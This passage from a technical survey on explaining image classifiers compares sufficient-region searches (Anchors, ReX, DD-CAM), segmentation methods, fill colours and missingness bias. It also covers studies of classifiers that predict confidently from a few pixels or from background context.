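For a photograph of a beagle, the anchor consisted of several parts of the dog. The network still gave "beagle" a probability above 90% when those parts appeared under water, in the sky or with a human body, which a grey fill could not have shown. However, Ribeiro and colleagues call the variants "quite unrealistic" and warn against using such explanations to compare images. Anchors did help 26 students predict a model's answers, but the students worked with tables and questions about a picture, not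 with image regions.

Anchors only require the most probable class to stay the same, which can hide the snow in the wolf example. Suppose there are only two classes, so the classifier predicts "wolf" when its probability is above 0.5, and each patch outside the anchor is visible half the time. The snow then has a precision of 1, and so does the head, because 0.60 is above 0.5. The body has a precision of 0.75, since the prediction changes only when neither the head nor the snow is visible. The snow and the head also have the same coverage, so the search could return either one. An engineer who saw only the head would have no reason to suspect the snow.

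### ReX

ReX, a tool by Chockler and colleagues, ranks pixels before it builds a region. It ranks them by responsibility, a score from a theory of what it means for one event to cause another. They define a pixel's responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal sufficient region that contains it, or 0 if no such region contains it. With a threshold of 0.9, the responsibilities of the four patches are 1 for the snow, 1/2 each for the head and the body, and 0 for the sky.

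Computing the score exactly for every pixel is infeasible, so ReX approximates it.

1. Cut the image at random into four rectangles and run the classifier on every combination of visible rectangles.
2. Score each rectangle, and pick the smallest combination that keeps the most probable class.
3. Cut the rectangles in that combination into four again, and continue until a piece has fewer than ten pixels or all four pieces score the same. If the class depends on two rectangles together, leave one whole while dividing the other.
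4. Do this from 20 random starting divisions and average the scores for each pixel.
5. Uncover pixels from the highest score downwards until the original class returns.

The published pseudocode does not quite match the definition. It scores a rectangle by how many others must be removed before the class depends on it. For the wolf at a threshold of 0.9, this would give snow, head and body 1/2 each, because the class depends on each of them once one other rectangle is removed. Anyone who wants to interpret the scores, and not just the final region, should check which rule their version uses.

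The final region is sufficient for the chosen fill, because ReX runs the classifier on it. ReX does not then remove unnecessary pixels, so the region may fail even the one-unit test. The number of classifier runs grows in proportion to the number of pixels, and processing an image took about six seconds on one graphics processor.

Chockler and colleagues also built regions from other tools' rankings in the same way, uncovering the highest-ranked pixels first. ReX's regions were smaller than those built from LIME's ranking. On ImageNet photographs, they covered an average of 3.3% of the picture for ResNet50, compared with 6.5% for LIME. For a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches, the averages were 16.9% for ReX and 22.5% for LIME. Chockler and colleagues describe ReX's regions as very close to minimal, but a comparison with other tools cannot establish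 that, since none of them finds the true minimum either.

The ranking can yield more than one region. In a photograph of a bus with a person standing in front of it, the rear tyre alone was enough for the classifier to predict "bus". Another region combined the front tyre with a small piece of the rear one.

### Delta debugging inside the network

*DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) searches among a network's internal units instead of the image's pixels. In a convolutional network, these units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each a grid of numbers showing where a learned pattern occurs. In a vision transformer, they are the vectors that represent the image patches, 196 of them in a typical model. The software hides a unit by setting it to zero, so it doesn't need replacement values for hidden pixels.

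The search uses delta debugging, a technique programmers use to find the part of an input that makes a program crash. It divides the units into two groups and hides each group in turn. If the prediction stays the same with a group hidden, the search discards that group and starts again with the rest. If it can't discard either group, it divides the units into smaller groups, down to single units. Delta debugging can remove many units at once, whereas backward selection removes them one at a time.

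The result can depend on how the units are grouped. Suppose the software applies delta debugging to the four patches of the wolf photograph, again with a threshold of 0.9. If it groups sky with head and body with snow, it hides the sky and head, and the remaining patches score 0.94. It then hides the body, and the search ends with the snow alone, which scores 0.92. If it instead groups sky with snow and head with body, it hides the sky and snow, and the remaining patches score 0.91. Neither the head nor the body reaches 0.9 alone, so the search ends with both. Running the search several times with the units in random order would reveal both results.

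For $M$ units, delta debugging takes between about $M \log M$ and $M^2$ runs of the network's last layers, and its result passes the one-unit test. For networks whose units' contributions add up to the final score, Khadka and colleagues test each unit only once and state that the same guarantee holds. The guarantee can fail when some units count against the predicted class. Suppose three units contribute +2, +3 and −4 to that class's lead over its only rival.

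- With all three, the lead is 1.
- Without the +2 unit it would be −1, so the software keeps that unit.
- Without the +3 unit it would be −2, so the software keeps that one as well.
- Without the −4 unit it rises to 5, so the software discards it.

The software returns the +2 and +3 units, although either alone would now keep the prediction. Repeating the pass until it removes no more units restores the guarantee.

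DD-CAM displays the remaining units as a heatmap stretched to the size of the image, and takes 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per image on average. The guarantee applies to the units, not to the bright area of the heatmap. Each unit can depend on a wide area of the image, so hiding everything outside the bright area may change the units' values and the prediction. The same is true of *OPTIMUS-Prime* (2026), which also projects a minimal sufficient set of internal features onto the image. For either method, an engineer can keep only the bright area, fill in the rest of the image and run the classifier once to check whether the prediction stays the same.

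### What each search returns

| Method | Returns | Guarantee | Cost | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | Pixels or patches, in separate regions | Probability at least $\tau$; passes the one-unit test | About $p^2/2$ runs per region | Probabilities |
| SIS with gradients | Pixels, in separate regions | Probability at least $\tau$ | About $p/100$ gradient steps per region | Gradients |
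| Anchors | Superpixels | Class stays the same in at least 95% of variants, with 95% confidence | Seconds to minutes | Predicted class |
| ReX | Pixels | Class stays the same with the chosen fill | About 6 seconds | Predicted class |
| DD-CAM | Internal units, shown as a heatmap | Class stays the same; full search passes the one-unit test | About 2 seconds | Internal activations |

The times come from different computers and models, so they give only a rough idea of scale. Bassan and colleagues avoid a search by training a classifier to output a sufficient region along with its prediction. This doesn't help an engineer check an existing classifier, because the training produces a different model.

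### Pixels or patches

Searching over single pixels gives the smallest regions, but they can be impossible to interpret. For one CIFAR-10 network, the regions that Carter and colleagues found covered 2.4% of the image on average, or about 24 pixels. The pixels were often scattered and showed nothing recognisable. An engineer would have to look up where each pixel lies in the original photograph to tell whether such a region belongs to the wolf or to the snow.

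Superpixels are easier to read, but they include pixels that the classifier doesn't need. If a 224 by 224 pixel photograph is divided into 60 superpixels, each contains about 840 pixels, or 1.7% of the picture. ReX's region for a ladybug covered less than 1%, so a single superpixel would typically have been larger.

The extra pixels in a patch can also hide the classifier's reliance on the wrong feature. A patch that mostly shows a wolf's head may include a thin strip of snow along the head's outline. If the strip alone keeps the prediction, the classifier depends on the snow, even though the patch seems to show that it uses the head. An engineer can check for this by running a pixel search inside the patch with everything else hidden. For a patch of 840 pixels, backward selection takes about 350,000 classifier runs, or six minutes at 1,000 images per second.

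### The effect of the threshold

Backward selection gives different regions for the wolf photograph depending on the threshold.

| Threshold | Regions returned |
|---|---|
| 0.60 | Snow; head |
| 0.90 | Snow; head and body |
| 0.915 | Snow |
| 0.93 | Head and snow |
| 0.95 | Head, body and snow |

Raising the threshold from 0.90 to 0.915 removes the animal from the results, although head and body still give 0.91. At 0.93 the head returns, but in the same region as the snow. Someone who saw only that region might conclude that the classifier needs to see a wolf, when the snow alone gives 0.92. (Body and snow are also sufficient at 0.93, but SIS doesn't return them because its regions can't overlap.)

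Trying several thresholds for the first region takes almost no extra computation. The order in which the search hides units doesn't depend on $\tau$, so the software can save the probabilities from one search and use them to find the region for any threshold.

The same threshold can be stricter for one model than for another. Carter and colleagues rescaled the probabilities of several CIFAR-10 networks to match their actual accuracy more closely, which leaves the predicted classes unchanged. With the threshold still at 0.99, the average region for ResNet18 grew from 2.5% to 3.5% of the image, and the number of test images that reached the threshold fell from 8,596 to 5,934. For VGG16, the number fell from 9,048 to 23. Part of the growth in region size may have occurred because a different set of images qualified, but comparing region sizes between two models still requires accounting for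 their confidence.

Requiring only that the class remain the top prediction avoids choosing a threshold, but when there are many classes, a region can meet this requirement with very weak evidence. Kelly and Chockler show a photograph that ResNet50 labels "washbasin" with a probability of 0.6. The sufficient region they found keeps that label with a probability of only 0.04. A larger region that was both sufficient and necessary gave 0.757, more than the whole photograph. Matching the original 0.6 required 82% of the image, because some of the added pixels lowered the probability.

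A threshold relative to the original prediction is a useful compromise. *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence* (2025) searches for sets of superpixels that keep at least 90% of the original score when the rest of the image is blurred. For the ladybug that ResNet50 recognised with a probability of 0.46, a fixed threshold of 0.9 would rule out any search, since even the full photograph scores below that. The 90% relative threshold would be 0.41.

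## Choosing how to divide the image and how to hide its parts

LIME and the searches for sufficient regions both need a way to divide the image into patches and something to cover the hidden ones. Engineers often leave both at the defaults. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) combined different divisions, sampling schemes and scoring formulas into more than 300 procedures and tested them on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with three networks. A procedure scored well if the class probability fell quickly when removing the pixels it ranked most important first, and slowly when removing the least important first. The division had a significant effect on the score, but the formula made little difference. With several thousand random samples, LIME's regression scored 25.8% and three rival formulas scored between 24.0% and 25.6%.

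### Four ways to divide a photograph

Quickshift, the default segmentation method in the LIME library, treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, three for colour and two for position. It links every pixel to a nearby one in a denser part of this space. Pixels whose links lead to the same density peak form a superpixel. The user cannot set the number of superpixels directly.

SLIC uses the same five coordinates but starts from $k$ centres on a regular grid. For a picture of $N$ pixels, the centres are $S=\sqrt{N/k}$ pixels apart. The algorithm assigns each pixel to the closest of the nearby centres, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. It measures closeness by
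$$D=\sqrt{d_c^2+\left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2},$$
where $d_c$ is the difference in colour and $d_s$ is the distance in the picture. A large $m$ gives compact patches of similar size, and a small $m$ lets them follow colour edges more closely.

Felzenszwalb's algorithm compares neighbouring pixels and joins areas into a patch when the difference across their border is small relative to the differences inside them. A clear sky may become one patch while fur is split into dozens, so the patches vary greatly in size.

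Watershed treats the picture as a landscape in which sharp changes of brightness are ridges. It floods the landscape from a set of starting points and draws borders where the waters meet. The compact version also factors in each pixel's distance from its starting point, which keeps the patches small and even.

Patches of very different sizes cause another problem in LIME. The user guide for visualime, another implementation of the method, warns that cosine distance is then a poor measure of how much a copy differs from the original. The distance depends on the number of patches hidden, regardless of their size, so hiding a sky that fills half the picture has the same effect on it as hiding a speck.

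### Agreement with areas that people marked

Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, compared these algorithms on microscope images of blood cells. Their network detected malaria with a test accuracy of 96.4%. They chose 100 images of infected cells, each with a single sign of the parasite. For the 85 that the network classified correctly, they compared LIME's highest-weighted superpixel with an area that a person had marked as relevant.

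| Division | Mean Jaccard index | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift, default settings | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Felzenszwalb | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Quickshift, tuned | 0.89 | 0.06 |
| SLIC | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| Compact watershed | 0.98 | 0.01 |

Compact watershed agreed most with the marked areas and default quickshift least, but Schallner and colleagues had tuned every method except default quickshift to maximise this agreement. Tuning raised quickshift's score by 0.37, far more than the 0.09 difference between tuned quickshift and compact watershed. The researchers warn that the ranking isn't universal and expect compact watershed to do worse on large, uneven features.

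An index of 0.98 is surprisingly high for a hand-marked area and an automatic patch, possibly because the calculation also counted pixels outside both areas as agreement. If the parasite and the patch each cover 1% of the picture, this method gives at least 98% even when they don't overlap. The ranking would then partly reflect patch size.

Matching the area a person marked is also a doubtful goal for this check. If the network had relied on a stain elsewhere on the slide, a correct explanation would have highlighted the stain instead of the marked area.

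### When one patch holds both object and background

Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek (2021), in *LIMEcraft*, point out that superpixel algorithms group pixels without regard to what they depict, so a single patch can contain parts of different objects. They found this especially common in medical images and in pictures with overlapping objects.

LIME shows or hides each patch as a whole and gives it one weight. Suppose a patch contains some snow that raises the probability of "wolf" by 0.4 and part of a husky's face that lowers it by 0.3. If the two effects add up, the patch gets a weight of 0.1, and the engineer notices neither effect.

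Telnoff and colleagues show how much patch borders can affect LIME's rankings. Many scanned pages in their collection carry an identification code that differs by document class, and earlier studies had found that classifiers use it as a shortcut. When the patches were text boxes found by character-recognition software, LIME ranked the code first on 15 of 60 pages. With SLIC patches, the code was in the top five on only 5 of those 15 pages. On the other ten, its average rank was about 39, and its worst was 71.

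Telnoff and colleagues say that SLIC dilutes the small code's importance by merging it with the paper around it. Merging alone wouldn't lower the weight if blank paper had no effect, because hiding the patch would still hide the code. Two other causes seem likely. First, SLIC sometimes splits the code over several patches, and LIME gives each part of a split feature a smaller weight. Second, hidden patches were filled with black, so hiding even blank white paper changes the page considerably.

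If text boxes are the only units, LIME cannot give a weight to a stamp, a ruled line or a stain outside them.

### Regions drawn by people or by segmentation models

LIMEcraft lets the user draw an outline or upload one, such as a radiologist's outline of a lung lesion. The software then divides the inside and the outside separately, so no patch crosses the outline. It also suggests how many patches to use on each side to keep their sizes similar. When checking for wrong features, the user would naturally outline the intended content. A watermark outside the outline can still end up in a patch with grass or sky, unless the user outlines it as well.

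Newer versions of LIME divide the image using a model trained to outline objects. In *Beyond Pixels*, Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024) used one such model, Segment Anything, on 100 ImageNet photographs. It produced about 21 regions per photograph, and they tuned the other segmentation algorithms to produce a similar number. LIME then highlighted up to three regions for each prediction.

| Division | Class kept with only the highlighted regions visible | Class lost with the highlighted regions hidden | Average rating by people (1 to 5) |
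|---|---|---|---|
| Segment Anything | 77 of 100 | 72 of 100 | 4.16 |
| SLIC | 74 | 39 | 3.01 |
| Quickshift | 68 | 33 | 1.99 |
| Felzenszwalb | 71 | 43 | 3.25 |
| Watershed | 79 | 44 | 2.59 |

The regions from Segment Anything were sufficient about as often as the others but necessary far more often, as expected of whole objects. Hiding an entire guitar removes all the evidence for "guitar", but the rest of the instrument stays visible when only three fragments are hidden.

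The ratings came from 87 people who judged how well the explanations of 20 photographs matched their intuitive understanding. The ratings indicate that people like clean outlines, but they don't measure whether the classifier used what lies inside them.

A region that covers a whole object can also hide a spurious feature. If the explanation highlights a whole dog, the classifier might be relying on its face or its collar. Knab and colleagues offer a second pass that divides the most important regions into their parts. Their software also discards regions smaller than 500 pixels, roughly a 22-by-22 square, and gives the leftover pixels to the nearest remaining region. This could merge a small watermark or a metal token on an X-ray into its surroundings, so an engineer looking for such features should lower the limit. Knab and colleagues acknowledge that traditional algorithms may work better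 when recognising the relevant features takes specialist knowledge.

### How a fill can hide the snow

Suppose a patch of snow has pixel values between 240 and 250, with a mean of 245, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). The LIME library hides a patch by painting it in its mean colour, so no pixel changes by more than 5 and the patch still looks like snow.

Suppose the classifier from the earlier snow example, which gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 with snow and 0.2 without it, recognises snow by its brightness. The mean-colour fill keeps the patch bright, so the probability is 0.9 in every copy. The wide-kernel formula then gives the snow a weight of $2(0.9-0.9)=0$, although the prediction depends entirely on it. A mid-grey fill (128) changes every pixel in the patch by at least 112, so the probability drops to 0.2 and the weight is 0.7, as before.

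Garreau and Mardaoui mention that a patch may get a weight near zero because the fill resembles it, even if the patch is important for the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues greyed patches out in their 2016 paper, so someone who repeats their husky and wolf study with the library's default fill instead could miss the classifier's reliance on snow. The library also accepts a fixed colour as the fill.

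Comparing two fills can show which property of a patch the classifier uses. Filling a patch with its mean colour removes its texture but keeps its brightness and hue, while filling it with grey removes all three. If the snow has a large weight with the grey fill and almost none with the mean colour, the classifier probably responds to the snow's brightness or colour rather than its texture.

No single fill colour hides every patch. Grey barely changes a patch of road or elephant, and black barely changes the dark edges of a brain scan. An engineer can find such cases by calculating the average change in pixel values for each patch. If the fill changed a patch by only a few units, the engineer can't tell from a weight near zero whether the classifier uses that patch.

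### What other fills leave behind

*IBO* (2024), a paper on tissue images, lists other common fills, including a blurred version of the patch, the average colour of the whole dataset, and random values from the picture's own brightness range. According to the paper, blurring obscures information without removing it.

Agarwal and Nguyen hid the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and used Inception-v3 to classify what remained. The model had correctly classified 92.3% of the original photographs.

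| Fill in place of the bird | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Generated background | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

A grey bird shape on a branch is still recognisable as a bird by its outline. The outline doesn't explain the 8.9% for generated backgrounds as easily, and some of those correct answers may come from the habitat. Blurring is particularly risky when searching for sufficient regions. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photographs, the classifier still gave the original class an average probability of 0.32.

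*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes a fill that reveals less of the hidden region's outline. It estimates each hidden pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours, solves the resulting equations for all hidden pixels together, and adds some noise. But if the hidden patch is in the middle of a snowfield, the fill will be nearly as bright as the original because the surrounding pixels are also snow.

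### Missingness bias

A fill that changes the patch a lot causes a different problem, because the fill itself can lower the classifier's probability. Agarwal and Nguyen describe a photograph of a freight car that a ResNet-50 recognised with a probability of 0.832. A grey square over part of the car lowered this to 0.391, and greying out superpixels in the background lowered it to 0.003, although the car was still visible. Much of the drop to 0.003 came from the grey, since the probability fell less when a generated background replaced the same superpixels. Judged by the grey fills alone, the classifier would seem to rely on the background more than on the car.

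In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) studied this effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. They blacked out 16-by-16-pixel squares and recorded a ResNet-50's predictions. When half of each photograph was hidden at random, the predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton", apparently because the network was classifying the pattern of black squares. Even when the least relevant squares were hidden first, the predictions changed quickly, and they were largely unrelated to the original class once a quarter of the photograph was black.

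Other plain colours had much the same effect, and so did using superpixels instead of squares. Blurring reduced the bias but did not remove it. With grey superpixels, Agarwal and Nguyen found that the classifier assigned about 20.5% of 100,000 LIME copies to just three classes: "jigsaw puzzle", "maze" and "hen-of-the-wood", a mushroom.

This undermines LIME because LIME hides about half of the image in nearly every copy. If the classifier classifies most of these copies as puzzles, the probability of "wolf" is close to zero whichever patches are visible, and the regression has little to fit except noise.

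Jain and colleagues tested how the fill colour affects LIME's explanations by running it with the eight colours made by setting red, green and blue each to zero or full strength. For each of the 28 pairs of colours, they compared the highest-ranked squares. For the ResNet-50, the explanations agreed little more than random ones. Some of this disagreement may be sampling noise, since they used 1,000 copies to estimate weights for 196 squares. All the colours except black and white are also far more garish than the fills people normally choose.

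In a second test, which doesn't depend on comparing colours, Jain and colleagues hid the squares that an explanation ranked highest and counted how often the ResNet-50's prediction changed. It changed about as often with the ResNet-50's own explanations as with explanations made for a different network or random ones. Hiding squares was so disruptive that it hardly mattered which ones were hidden.

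Their ResNet-50 had seen only cropped and mirrored photographs during training. Networks that train on partly covered pictures should be less affected, so the bias is worth measuring for each classifier. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) uses a formula that needs no labels:
$$\text{bias}=\sum_c q_c\ln\frac{q_c}{p_c},$$
where $p_c$ is the share of complete images that the classifier assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of partly hidden ones. The bias is 0 if hiding patches leaves the split between "tumor" and "healthy" unchanged, and 0.37 if it changes the split from 50:50 to 10:90.

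In one study, a vision transformer trained on brain scans tended to classify a scan as healthy when black squares covered parts of it, even when the tumour was still visible. The same bias would distort a search for sufficient regions. On a scan that the model classifies as healthy, the black squares themselves make that classification more likely, so almost any small region would appear sufficient.

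### Reducing the bias

A vision transformer does not need a fill for hidden squares. It represents each square of the image by a list of numbers, called a token, that also records the square's position. Jain and colleagues removed the tokens of the hidden squares and left the others unchanged. The transformer then mostly kept its original prediction, or changed to a related class, even when large parts of the image were missing. LIME explanations of its predictions also did clearly better than random ones in the test that hides the highest-ranked squares.

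The explanation no longer depends on the fill colour because there is no fill, but that consistency isn't evidence that the explanation is right. Superpixels rarely line up with the squares, so Jain and colleagues removed every token that a hidden superpixel touched, which hides slightly more than intended.

Retraining a ResNet on photographs with half the squares blacked out reduced the bias and made the network's explanations distinguishable from random ones. However, the retrained network is a different model and may not have learned the same shortcut as the classifier the engineer wants to check. Retraining therefore helps most when the retrained version is the one that will be deployed.

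Sridhar and colleagues leave the classifier as it is and correct its outputs. They replace $z$, the list of class scores before the classifier converts them to probabilities, with $Wz+b$. They choose $W$ and $b$ so that partly hidden images tend to get the same answer as the complete ones. The method works best with a separate correction for each share of hidden patches. The correction requires little computation, and in their medical tests it often reduced the bias more than retraining or changing the architecture did.

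For this check, though, the correction has a drawback, because it learns to restore the classifier's original answer whatever the hidden patches contained, even when the change in answer was justified. LIME then explains the classifier and the correction together, so a region found this way should also pass a direct test on the uncorrected classifier.

### Generated fills

Agarwal and Nguyen replaced the grey fill with content from an inpainter, a model that completes missing parts of a photograph. LIME's copies then no longer clustered in a few puzzle-like classes. The error in locating the object fell slightly, from 28.05% to 26.55%. Explanations score better on this measure when they highlight the labelled object, so a method that correctly exposed a classifier's reliance on the background would score badly.

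Inpainters can also add evidence for the class. Agarwal and Nguyen's inpainter worked well when it replaced a bird with background, but when they kept the bird and used the inpainter to generate a new background, it produced unrealistic scenes containing feathers and beaks. A search for a small sufficient region requires this second kind of completion, since nearly the whole picture is hidden. If the classifier still predicts "bird", the reason may be a generated beak outside the region.

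Snow is a problem for inpainting too. If LIME hides one patch of a snowfield, the inpainter will probably fill it with more snow to match the surroundings. The probability of "wolf" then doesn't change, so the patch gets almost no weight, as with the mean-colour fill. Hiding the whole snowfield at once makes this less likely, but an inpainter trained on many photographs of wolves in snow might still paint the snow back. The engineer should look at a few dozen of the generated pictures before trusting any weights based on them.

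### Testing whether a region persists

The following procedure varies the fill, the division and the random seed. It works for LIME and for the searches for sufficient regions.

1. Hide the entire picture with each candidate fill and run the classifier. If it already gives the class in question, that fill can't show that a region is sufficient.
2. Choose at least three fills of different kinds, such as grey, blur and generated content. Black, grey and white are too similar, since a ResNet may see a puzzle in all three.
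3. Choose at least three divisions, for example quickshift, SLIC and the regions from a segmentation model.
4. Run every combination with several random seeds.
5. Compare the highlighted regions in pairs.

With five seeds, this makes 45 runs. At the 4.4 seconds per explanation that Lindl and colleagues reported, LIME would take a little over three minutes per photograph, plus the time to generate any fills.

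The Jaccard index can again measure the similarity of two regions. Counting pixels rather than patches allows comparison of regions from different divisions of the image. For example, if one region covers 10% of the image, the other covers 8%, and they share 6%, their union covers 12% and the similarity is 0.5.

Whether a similarity of 0.5 is high depends on the size of the regions. Two regions that each cover 10% of the picture share about 1% of it by chance, which gives a similarity of 0.05. If each covers 40%, the similarity expected by chance is 0.25. The report should state the chance level next to the measured value.

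It also helps to average the similarities separately for pairs that differ only in the seed, only in the fill, or only in the division. If the averages are 0.85, 0.30 and 0.70, the sampling is stable and the division matters somewhat, but the fill largely determines which region LIME highlights. If pairs that differ only in the seed have a low similarity, the engineer needs more samples before interpreting the other two averages.

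Low similarity between runs can be misleading when the suspected feature is large. On a wide snowfield, LIME may highlight the left side in one run and the right side in the next, so the regions hardly overlap although both show snow. An engineer who suspects the snow can outline it in advance and measure what share of each highlighted region lies inside the outline. If snow covers 30% of the photograph but makes up 90% of the highlighted area in nearly every run, the result is consistent even though the patches change.

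The engineer should set the standard, and any exceptions to it, before looking at the results. For example, the standard might be that a pixel counts only if at least 40 of the 45 runs highlight it. A mean-colour fill that changes the snow by only 5 units can't show that the classifier ignores the snow, but the rule for excluding such fills must apply to every patch, not only the suspicious ones.

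A region that fails the standard provides no evidence about whether the classifier relies on the snow.

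## Correct predictions from regions that do not show the object

A region can pass every check that varies the fill, division and random seed and still contain nothing that a person would connect with the class. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a classifier is confident about pixels in which people see no meaningful features. This is harder to deal with than a classifier's reliance on snow behind a wolf, because an engineer can name the snow and test its effect.

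### Confident answers from a few dozen pixels

In 2021, Carter and colleagues trained three kinds of convolutional network on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include airplane, ship and bird. For each test image that a network classified with at least 99% confidence, they used backward selection to find a small region that kept the confidence that high. They filled the rest of the image with the average colour of the whole dataset. The regions covered 2.2% to 2.5% of the image on average, depending on the network, or about 22 to 26 of its 1,024 pixels.

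They also ran the same networks on a fixed 5% of each image, the 51 pixels that the search would have hidden last.

| Network | Accuracy on whole images | On the chosen 5% | On a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 94.8% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 93.3% | 10.0% |

On average, the networks were 1.2 to 3.5 percentage points more confident on the chosen pixels than on the whole images. With random pixels, they were no more accurate than guessing, so their accuracy depends on which 51 pixels remain.

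The search keeps the pixels that preserve the network's own answer, right or wrong, so the first two columns should match when the search succeeds. Their equal accuracy therefore means that it succeeded on nearly every image.

People did far worse. Four volunteers classified 100 images that the networks had classified correctly and confidently. Their average accuracy was 19.2% with 5% of the pixels visible, 40.0% with 30% visible and 68.2% with half visible. People score roughly 94% on whole CIFAR-10 images. Carter and colleagues suggest that colour helped the volunteers beat the 10% expected from guessing, since blue pixels make an airplane, a ship or a bird more likely. The sample is small, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

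The comparison also favors the network because backward selection chose the pixels for it, running it more than 500,000 times per image, while the volunteers had no pixels chosen for them. Testing the same pixels on a second network is fairer. One ResNet18 classified the pixels chosen for it with 94.8% accuracy, but another ResNet18, with the same training data and a different random start, reached only 25.8% on them. ResNet20 reached 29.2% and VGG16 27.5%. These other networks were only a little more accurate than the volunteers.

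Carter and colleagues conclude that many different patterns in CIFAR-10 predict the label and that each network learns its own. A region is therefore specific to one trained network, and an engineer who retrains the network needs to compute the regions again, even with the same data and architecture.

### Plates, bamboo and sky

On ImageNet, Carter and colleagues examined a pretrained Inception v3 with a 90% confidence threshold. The network reached that confidence on 23,080 of the 50,000 validation images, and the average region covered 9.1% of the picture. Region size varied by class, from 1.1% for "bearskin", a tall fur hat, to 40.0% for "English foxhound".

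For a pizza, the region lay mostly on the edge of the plate and the table. For a giant panda, it included bamboo, and for a traffic light and a street sign, it was in the sky. Carter and colleagues warn that such a network might do badly on other round things on tables, and that makers of self-driving cars should check for similar faults. They support the general claim with example pictures and a map of pixel positions, but they do not count how many regions miss the object.

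These examples also differ from the scattered CIFAR-10 pixels, because people can recognise a plate or bamboo and understand why it would help. Such context is informative. Janouskova and colleagues cite an experiment in which a classifier trained only on ImageNet backgrounds correctly identified nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained only on foregrounds got wrong.

Across 1,000 randomly chosen photographs, the regions clustered along the image borders. Carter and colleagues take this as a sign that the network relies heavily on backgrounds, since the labelled objects are often near the centre. This is the weakest part of their evidence, because the search method itself may have produced the pattern. On CIFAR-10, tie-breaking and the gradient version of the search had each drawn regions towards the edges, and every ImageNet region came from the gradient version.

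Carter and colleagues reply that the regions are valid whichever search finds them, because each one keeps the prediction. That is true, but it doesn't show that the network depends more on the border than on the centre, because a different search can find different regions. *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (Kelly, Chanchal and Blake, 2025) cites earlier tests in which ReX's regions almost always lay inside or overlapped the outlines people had drawn around the objects. Overlap is a lenient standard, but these results are still hard to reconcile with regions that lie mainly at the border.

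The effect also depends on the network. With only the chosen 10% of pixels visible, Inception v3 still classified 73.9% of the validation images correctly, down from 77.2%. ResNet50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 45.1%. Carter and colleagues show example regions for a vision transformer but give no average.

### Training new networks on the chosen pixels

The networks might be overconfident on strange inputs. To test whether the chosen pixels carry real signal, Carter and colleagues trained new networks from scratch on those pixels alone, replacing all the others with a constant value in both the training and test images.

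| Data and network | Trained on whole images | Trained on chosen pixels | Trained on random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (5% of pixels), ResNet20 | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (5%), ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 51.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (5%), VGG16 | 93.7% | 92.6% | 53.7% |
| ImageNet (10%), Inception v3 | 77.2% | 71.4% | 64.5% |
| ImageNet (10%), ResNet50 | 76.1% | 65.7% | 55.7% |

(Each network was tested on images treated in the same way as its training images.)

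Carter and colleagues conclude that the chosen pixels contain a valid statistical signal in the benchmark, one that a network can learn and apply to new images. On this view the fault lies in the data, so better training methods alone may not remove it.

The last column makes the ImageNet result harder to interpret, because a random 10% of the pixels is enough for an accuracy of 64.5%. Choosing the pixels adds only about seven points. If the correct class only has to be among the network's five best guesses, random pixels did better than chosen ones (85.4% vs. 83.7%). A random 10% may also still show what is in the picture. Inception v3 takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels, so about 8,900 remain, spread evenly over the picture. That is about as many as in a thumbnail of 94 by 94, in which people can usually recognise a dog.

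### How the choice of pixels can reveal the label

The search used the original network's classification of the whole image to choose pixels, so the chosen pixels, unlike random ones, can carry information about that classification. A new network could learn which choices of pixels go with which answer, and so copy the original network without learning much about the objects.

Results in the supplement to the 2021 paper strongly suggest this. Carter and colleagues also trained each kind of network on pixels that another kind had chosen.

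| New network | Trained on whole images | Trained on 5% chosen by ResNet18 | Trained on 5% chosen by ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 92.5% | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| VGG16 | 93.7% | 94.9% | 92.5% |
| ResNet18 | 95.2% | 95.0% | 92.5% |

ResNet20 was more accurate with 5% of the pixels than with all of them when ResNet18 had chosen the 5%. Discarding 95% of an image cannot add information about the object, so the improvement must have come from the selection. In every case, the new network's accuracy was close to that of the network that chose the pixels (92.5% for ResNet20 and 95.2% for ResNet18). ResNet20 gained more on a set of corrupted CIFAR-10 images, rising from 69.4% to 75.1%. These results fit leakage from the choosing network better than they fit Carter and colleagues' interpretation, that the pixels are predictive whatever the architecture.

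*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) describes an extreme case of such leakage in explanation methods that train two networks together. The first network, the selector, receives the full image and picks the pixels to keep, and the second predicts the class from those pixels alone. On handwritten digits, a method called L2X reached 96.0% accuracy while keeping a single pixel per image. The value of one pixel can't show whether a digit is a 3 or an 8. The selector had recognised the digit from the full image and encoded the class in the position of the pixel it kept, for instance one position for every 3 and another for every 8. Jethani and colleagues prove that such methods need to keep at most one pixel per image when training succeeds completely, provided that the image fully determines the class and there are at least as many pixels as classes.

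To detect the trick, they train a separate evaluator on images in which each pixel independently has a 50% chance of staying visible. The positions of the visible pixels carry no information about the class, so the evaluator can only learn from what those pixels show. Its accuracy on the single pixels that L2X selected was 11.4%, about chance level.

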